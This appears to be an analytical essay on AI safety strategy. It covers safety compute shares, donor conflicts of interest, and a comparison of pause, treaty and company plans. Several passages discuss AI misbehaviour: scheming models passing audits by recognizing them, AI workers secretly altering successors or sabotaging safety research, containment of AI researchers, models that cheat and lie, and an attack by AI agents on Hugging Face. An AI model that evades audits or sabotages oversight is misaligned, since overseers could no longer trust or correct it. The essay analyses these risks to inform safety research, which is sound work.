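
$$\dot{S} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the safety share and $\sigma$ is about 0.086 a month. At the starting share of 5 percent, a month's research therefore cuts all later danger by about 8 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company also learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so the company has to quadruple the safety share to double it.

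Gan's regulator lets customers lose about 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months. If the company takes computing power only from customers and holds the safety share constant, it can raise that share to 14.8 percent within that limit. Safety knowledge then accumulates 36 percent faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. The chance falls to 51 percent if the company instead starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its endpoint. This schedule does better because early knowledge protects against more of the danger to come and early computing power is worth less to customers.

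Gan's shares need converting before anyone can compare them with Anthropic's.

| Figure | Share of all computing power | Share of research computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Not published | About 6% |
| Gan's starting point | 5% | 9% |
| Gan's best constant share | 14.8% | 23% |
| Gan's best schedule, at the start | More than 33% | More than 40% |

By this comparison, Anthropic devotes less to safety than Gan's imaginary company does before the regulator intervenes, although Anthropic's cautious counting may explain some of the difference. Gan also cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

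The model also implies that companies that would rather add safety research than slow down may need to do both. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power, chips for safety research should come from capability research before they come from serving customers. By his reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs in early 2026 were for uses other than paid services. That category is broader than capability research, but he concludes that Anthropic should probably make room for more safety work by slowing its capability work.

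The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 percent, the project's judgment for a stricter safety regime. His model includes rivals only as a limit on how long the company may delay, and it assumes the danger ends after 18 months. The results also depend on whether safety research speeds up capabilities. A regulator who doesn't know this in advance can choose a share that leaves the risk about six percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Auditing such a rule would require separating safety work from capability work, which Anthropic did for one week using best-effort labels.

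### The case that safety work gives cover

The legitimization argument is that safety teams bring a company talented staff and public goodwill, that this goodwill weakens pressure for regulation, and that the race continues without regulation.

Critics usually make only part of this argument. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik doubts Anthropic's claims about its mission. The newspaper promotes another of his columns as calling the industry's regulatory proposals "tantamount to self-regulation". A Fudan University analysis reports that observers linked Anthropic's call for a possible pause to its share sale, since the company had reportedly filed for the sale days earlier.

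The first step has good support. OpenAI's 2023 announcement was also a recruitment advertisement that urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Hiltzik counts 42 uses of the capitalized term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, so the company evidently wants investors to know about its mission. This doesn't make the mission insincere. Companies also have legal reasons to tell investors about serious dangers.

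There is much less evidence that goodwill weakens regulation. Ghaffary reports that in September 2026, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Later that month the White House reached a voluntary accord with the companies instead of regulating them. But President Trump had rejected new rules because he thought fears about AI were "a hoax", which suggests that safety teams had not reassured him. Amodei, who runs the company with the strongest reputation for safety, was asking for regulation. To establish this step, critics would need a case in which lawmakers weakened a rule because they trusted a company's safety work.

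The race has continued, but it might have done so without any safety teams. OpenAI provides a rough test, because it broke up its best-known safety team in 2024 amid bad publicity and its computing power kept growing at about the same pace. The company evidently didn't need that team to keep racing. But it still had other safety staff, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a company with none.

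### Three replies

Defenders of company safety teams often say that developers would race even without such teams. This argument is convincing for the race as a whole but less so for a particular company. A researcher who would refuse to work for a reckless developer might join Anthropic and help it build more capable models.

Anthropic hopes to justify this by setting standards that its rivals will copy. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that the safety case then depends on what rivals do instead of on Anthropic slowing down. He also thinks rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it competes with them for more contracts. Rivals have adopted similar safety frameworks, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but how much this helps depends on how well the frameworks' rules work.

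OpenAI and Anthropic both give a second reply, that some research needs frontier models, which is sometimes true. In one study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that only Anthropic had, but the study's main runs used small open models. Companies can also give outsiders access, as Anthropic is doing with its embedded evaluators. And the need to study the best existing model doesn't justify building a better one.

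The third reply is that people inside companies have raised the alarm. Leike drew attention to the computing shortage when he resigned. The State of AI describes how Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, left the company in 2026. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and within days Amodei and Altman were calling for slower development. Other events, including the attack on Hugging Face, had also worried them, so his resignation was at most one cause.

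Insiders can only do this if they are free to speak. According to Kahn, OpenAI in 2024 required departing staff to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. As long as such terms exist, the people who know most may say little in public.

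### Did research replace the promise to pause?

The legitimization argument would be stronger if a company had replaced a promise to stop with a promise to do research. The obvious case to examine is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

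METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, has checked some of this reporting. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of that evidence, which is still better than relying on Anthropic alone.

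It is harder to tell whether Anthropic does more safety research than it did before the revision, because the 6 percent figure comes from July and there is no published share from before February. The record shows that Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with planning and disclosure, but it does not show a larger research effort.

Anthropic also began to support a collective pause in mid-2026, when, according to The Decoder, it said the world should have the option to slow or stop frontier development so that alignment research could catch up. In The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, the company warns that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds the same position in the prospectus, along with a business plan that relies on AI systems improving their successors.

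Anthropic has sometimes slowed down without a binding commitment to pause. According to the prospectus, it delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, and Gan notes that it has also delayed releases. These decisions may have reduced risk, but outsiders cannot count on Anthropic to make them again. Hiltzik points out that ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust meant to protect its mission. The public is therefore relying mainly on the founders' judgment, and a binding commitment would have reduced that reliance.

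### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Much of the outside funding that could reduce companies' control over safety research comes from people and organizations whose wealth depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than all eleven listed funders expect to give in 2026.

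The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. A regulation that reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent would have cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, over five times its estimated safety grants for 2026. The foundation could still fund excellent technical research, but it would need unusual independence to fund a campaign for a halt.

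The terms that Delaware's attorney general negotiated require OpenAI's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so people who oversaw the company would also decide whether the foundation funded the company's critics.

Coefficient's position is less direct. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Meta, which also develops frontier models. EA Crux Project, a machine-written wiki whose claims need checking, lists him as an early backer of Anthropic. It says Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another major safety donor, led an investment round that valued Anthropic at $550 million. Anthropic's listing could value it at up to $2 trillion.

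These investments could make donors reluctant to support work that threatens AI companies, but they don't prove that this has happened. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Stan puts the grant at $36 million and warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. In this case, though, the money at least let investigators work without depending on OpenAI for income.

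Disclosing conflicts of interest helps, and so does keeping donors with a financial interest out of decisions about individual grants. In 2017, Coefficient recommended $30 million for OpenAI and published its director's personal ties to OpenAI staff. The disclosure let readers judge the conflict but didn't remove it. Money committed in advance gives grantees more protection. Resolution, for example, can criticize AI companies' alignment plans more safely while it has $108 million that neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's shareholders can take back.

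## What the same money is expected to buy under each plan

Secure funding like Resolution's lets researchers criticize any plan, but a donor still has to decide what the research is for. The table below compares seven plans on that question. The dates for Plan A come from ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, in which researchers spend 2035 to 2039 perfecting ways to train honest, altruistic AI and to check that it is safe. "Not stated" means that the plan leaves a question open.

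| Plan | Result expected | Deadline | Who does the research | Needs frontier models? | What counts as success | If the research fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated researcher that helps align its successors | March 2028 | AI systems, directed by people | Yes | In 2023, evidence that convinces other researchers; for the 2028 system, not stated | Slow or stop work on systems it can't safeguard |
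| Anthropic | Interpretability that detects most problems in a model | 2027 | Staff, academics and AI systems | For some of it | Catching most problems; how to measure this is not stated | Stop, if the company concludes that it can't build AI safely |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Better control of models and of automated research | Not stated | People, with AI systems upgrading the safeguards | For work on automated research | Very low risk before a joint project begins | Deterrence continues |
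| *AI as Normal Technology* | Fewer accidents and better evidence about the risk | Not stated | Researchers with opposing views | Not stated | Fewer accidents, without a guarantee | Other defences limit the harm |
| Plan C | AI systems fit to take over safety research | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months | Contained AI systems, checked by people | Yes | Systems that would make their successors safer and wiser | Hand over at high risk, or let a rival overtake |
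| Plan A | AI that people can understand thoroughly or prove safe | 2035–2039, with extensions | Vast numbers of AI systems, checked by people | Yes, up to the level of top experts | Near certainty of full alignment | The pause continues while the deal lasts |
| MIRI's treaty | Methods that would work on superintelligence | None; possibly decades | Alignment researchers; who pays them is not stated | Existing ones only | A years-long record and an expert consensus | The halt continues |

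It is true only in a weak sense that every plan endorses alignment research. Supporters of all seven would like researchers to know more about how AI systems behave and why, but they disagree about which results would count as success. If OpenAI's automated researcher worked on schedule in March 2028, OpenAI would have met its target, but MIRI's treaty would probably have made the training run that produced it illegal. If interpretability caught most problems by 2027, Anthropic would have met Amodei's goal, but the two governments in Plan A would still keep their ceiling on capabilities.

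The plans also differ in how much a successful method can cost. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* says that a leading company under Plan C might solve alignment and then give the solution to its competitors. This works only if the solution is cheap, because competitors who are racing hard would refuse an expensive one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that an aligned superintelligence is probably impossible at maximum speed, just as nobody can build a safe car without paying for seat belts. A method that doubled the cost of training would be usable under Plan A, where every developer works under the same ceiling, but under Plan C it might protect only one company's models for a few months.

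### A billion dollars in four parts

Suppose a donor splits $1 billion equally among four projects. That total is about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

| Project, $250 million each | OpenAI and Anthropic | Plan A | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audits of existing models | Useful | Useful | Legal |
| Alignment experiments on each new frontier model | Essential | Essential, below the ceiling | Banned once they require a large new model |
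| Containing AI systems that do research | Essential | Essential | Legal, but with less to do |
| A replacement for machine learning that people can analyse mathematically | Optional | A hope for the later stages | Restricted if it would bring superintelligence closer |

The audits, modelled on Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a planted problem, are the closest thing to a project that everyone would fund. Hendrycks and colleagues want better control of individual models, and Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for interpretability. Even a donor who agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that today's researchers can't solve alignment might pay for audits, because catching a model scheming would help the campaign for a halt.

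In the first year, researchers could experiment on the best existing frontier model whether or not a treaty was in force. Under OpenAI's plan, and under any plan based on Leike's idea of aligning one model at a time, the money would pay for experiments on the next model once a company trained it. Under the treaty there would be no new model of that size. Researchers could continue training an old one, but only up to $10^{23}$ FLOP. That is 2 to 2.5 percent of the computation that Scher and colleagues list for two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

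The containment money would go towards stopping AI workers from harming the research they are supposed to do. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, the greatest danger is that an AI system secretly alters its successor to share its aims, and the second greatest is sabotage of safety research. A ban on large training runs would remove most opportunities to tamper with a successor. But inspectors would still need good monitoring tools because, as Scher and colleagues point out, checking that existing AI systems aren't doing dangerous research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

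The sharpest conflict is over the fourth project. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hopes that the AI researchers of Plan A will eventually replace today's machine learning with "some sort of more mathematical AI" and prove that it is aligned, or that it will at least accept correction. He calls this the best case, and he speaks for himself, not for the AI Futures Project. Success would remove much of the need for audits, because people would know from the system's design what it would do.

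Scher and colleagues have a strong reason to restrict such work. They think other kinds of AI would probably need far less computing power than machine learning does, so limits on chips might not stop anyone from building them. They also expect these projects to be hard to find, since a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough. The treaty's technical body could permit the research under monitoring or prohibit it, in which case member governments could not fund, host, publish or teach it.

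Even purely theoretical work faces this conflict, because a theory good enough to prove a new kind of AI safe might also explain how to build it. Timing matters somewhat, because under Plan A AI systems would do most of this work in guarded data centres in the late 2030s, whereas $250 million spent now would pay human theorists who publish in journals. A donor worried about Article VIII could reasonably start by funding proofs about the limits of existing training methods, and wait to fund the design of new methods until governments have agreed who may see the results.

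### Thirty years of work

A pessimist about alignment might object that the division of the money hardly matters. In the two-speed model used earlier for human-feedback training, alignment research has to finish before capability research produces superintelligence. If alignment research needs 30 more years at its current speed and superintelligence is five years away, doubling that speed would cut the 30 years to 15, which is still ten years too late.

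To finish in five years, the field would have to work six times as fast. If speed rose in proportion to spending, the listed safety funders' $1.8 billion a year would have to grow to about $11 billion. Returns would more likely diminish, and if speed rose with the square root of spending, the field would need 36 times as much money, or about $65 billion a year. That is roughly 9 percent of the four largest technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026, so governments could provide it, but no existing donor could.

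For this pessimist, time therefore matters more than money, but a grant that looks hopeless during a race could still be one of the best available during a halt. At its current speed, the research needs a delay of 25 years beyond the expected arrival of superintelligence, and doubling the speed cuts that to ten. One Plan A author's estimate implies that an agreement would have a 7 percent chance of failing each year, which gives it an 18 percent chance of lasting 25 years and a 50 percent chance of lasting ten. Doubling the speed would nearly triple the chance of finishing before the agreement collapsed.

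Help from AI systems could change the answer more than either. Under the roadmap's formula, systems that multiply labour for AI research by 15 multiply labour for safety research by about five. Thirty years of work would then take about six years, slightly longer than the pause in Plan A. A company with a 12-month lead would need a thirtyfold speedup to finish the same work in that time. The pessimist may reply that AI systems can't do the part of the work that takes 30 years, and the model can't settle that.

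If time is the scarcer resource, a donor might do better to spend some of the billion on getting more of it, for example by funding equipment for checking what happens inside data centres. According to the estimate in 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. MIRI's treaty would also need this equipment, and people who are undecided about slowing down may want it too. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of a slower pace outweigh the drawbacks, but their *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for speeding up verification technology so that governments have the option. Supporters of Plan A and of a halt may find it easier to agree on funding verification than on funding several kinds of alignment research.

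### One audit, opposite conclusions

Agreement about which audits to fund would not produce agreement about their results. Suppose a frontier model passes the best audit available. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model is scheming, and let $m$ be the chance that a scheming model would pass. If a model that isn't scheming always passes, then

$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

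A company and a supporter of a halt can both reason correctly from the same audit result and reach different estimates of the chance that a model is scheming. The company might start at 10 percent and think the audit misses one schemer in five. After the model passes, the company's estimate falls to about 2 percent, which it may treat as permission to continue. The supporter of a halt might start at 50 percent and think a capable schemer would recognize the audit and pass four times out of five, so their estimate falls only to 44 percent.

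More audits of the same kind wouldn't make the two sides agree. If the model passed a second, independent audit, the company's estimate would fall to 0.4 percent and the halt supporter's to 39 percent. Both would learn much more from research into $m$, how often a scheming model passes the audit. That research requires scheming models to test, and the halt supporter could object that the ones researchers catch or create are easier to detect than the ones that matter. Still, it is probably a better use of audit money than repeating a test whose reliability is in dispute.

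They would also disagree about how much a model's passing an audit shows about later models. A company following Leike's plan needs to know about the next model. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. For them, a clean audit of today's model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and development has to stop before the dangerous model exists.

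The plans also differ on what should happen if the programme finds that alignment is much harder than expected. For MIRI, that would strengthen the case for stopping immediately. Under Plan A, governments would extend the pause. In *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a company that gives up on handing control to aligned AI may keep making its systems more capable, up to the highest level it can still contain. It would then use them to help develop an alternative, such as copying human minds into computers.

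Narayanan and Kapoor might see the finding as progress, because it would help settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk. The finding would also weaken their case for relying mainly on other defences.

### What would change their minds

Few plans come with a published list of findings that would make their supporters abandon them. The clearest descriptions of such findings come from arguments between people who already agree the danger is serious.

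In one public exchange, a supporter of a global shutdown and a supporter of Plan A tried to find the beliefs that divided them. The Plan A supporter mainly worried that a 30-year agreement would break down, as such agreements often had in war games run by the plan's supporters. The other important question was how much each extra year of delay would raise the chance of solving alignment, and supporters of Plan A were trying to survey people they respected about this. The Plan A supporter thought only someone who considered current alignment plans almost hopeless should reject Plan A in favour of a longer stop.

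Evidence that agreements last longer than the war games imply would favour a long halt, while evidence that help from contained human-level systems makes alignment much easier would favour Plan A. A survey is a poor way to establish the claim about alignment, because it would mostly record what respondents already believed. Several years of using such systems on problems with known answers would be more convincing, but a strict halt might prevent anyone from building the systems.

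The shutdown supporter doubted that the two proposals were so far apart. Both start by bringing the race under control, and the body that runs a shutdown could later approve new development when researchers produce credible safety cases. The Plan A supporter answered that this would be a return to Plan A. But they disagreed about what a safety case has to prove. The Plan A supporter would let development continue on good evidence that people could contain the next system. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt require confidence in alignment itself. Experiments on containment could therefore persuade Plan A supporters to go ahead while leaving MIRI's conditions unmet.

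Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that alignment is off track, and their evidence is that developers haven't solved far easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie. If developers fixed these faults and the fixes held for years, that argument would be much weaker. But they also expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a failure. On that view, no result from today's models could be enough to persuade them. Even solving alignment might not end the halt at once, because they expect world leaders to want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.

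Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers couldn't build AI safely, but that statement doesn't specify what evidence would convince the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* proposes a more formal arrangement for a single shared project to build human-level AI. The project would continually assess whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and it would have to be able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence went against it. It would set limits in advance beyond which work had to stop, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Such limits are most useful when people set them before knowing how close they are to crossing them.

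Fist and colleagues also want thresholds set in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research into work that makes further automation safer. MIRI's researchers would halt AI training in response to the same finding, whereas under this proposal the companies would spend more on alignment research.

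### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Most of these disputes are about facts. People disagree about how hard alignment is, when superintelligence will arrive, whether AI systems can do the research and how long an agreement would last. More information would help with each, though it might come too late.

The deadline is the easiest to test, since everyone will eventually see who was right. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for such automation ran from 2028 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. These dates alone could change what a donor should do. If superintelligence were 20 years away, doubling the speed of research would finish the pessimist's 30 years of work with five years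 to spare, without a halt. Doubling the money might not be enough. If speed rose with the square root of spending, the work would take about 21 years, a year too long.

People with similar estimates of the danger can still favor different plans. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Plan A estimates a 10 to 30 percent chance of extinction from AI, according to ITmedia. Scher and colleagues say that even 10 percent is unacceptable. These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but they differ much less than the plans do, which range from continuing to build frontier models to negotiating a ten-year slowdown to banning large training runs.

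Scher and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators impose strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Someone who applied that standard would consider the company's 2 percent risk after the clean audit too high, even if they accepted every number behind it. If the highest acceptable risk were one in a thousand, the company would have to reduce its estimate more than twentyfold. More evidence would help reduce the estimate that far only if the model were that safe.

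Both sides, though, recognize that leaders may have to choose between risks. The 80,000 Hours summary compares Plan A's 15 percent chance of catastrophe to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

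Much depends on what each person expects to happen if a developer stops. Suppose a developer thinks its own superintelligence would have a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's would have a 20 percent chance. If the rival is certain to go ahead when the developer stops, building first lowers the risk by five percentage points. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has given a similar reason, that the race would happen even without him. A halt supporter who accepts both estimates may still oppose building, because an enforced halt would stop the rival as well. Better alignment research could lower the 15 percent risk. Governments would have to try to negotiate a verifiable halt to find out whether the rival would really go ahead.
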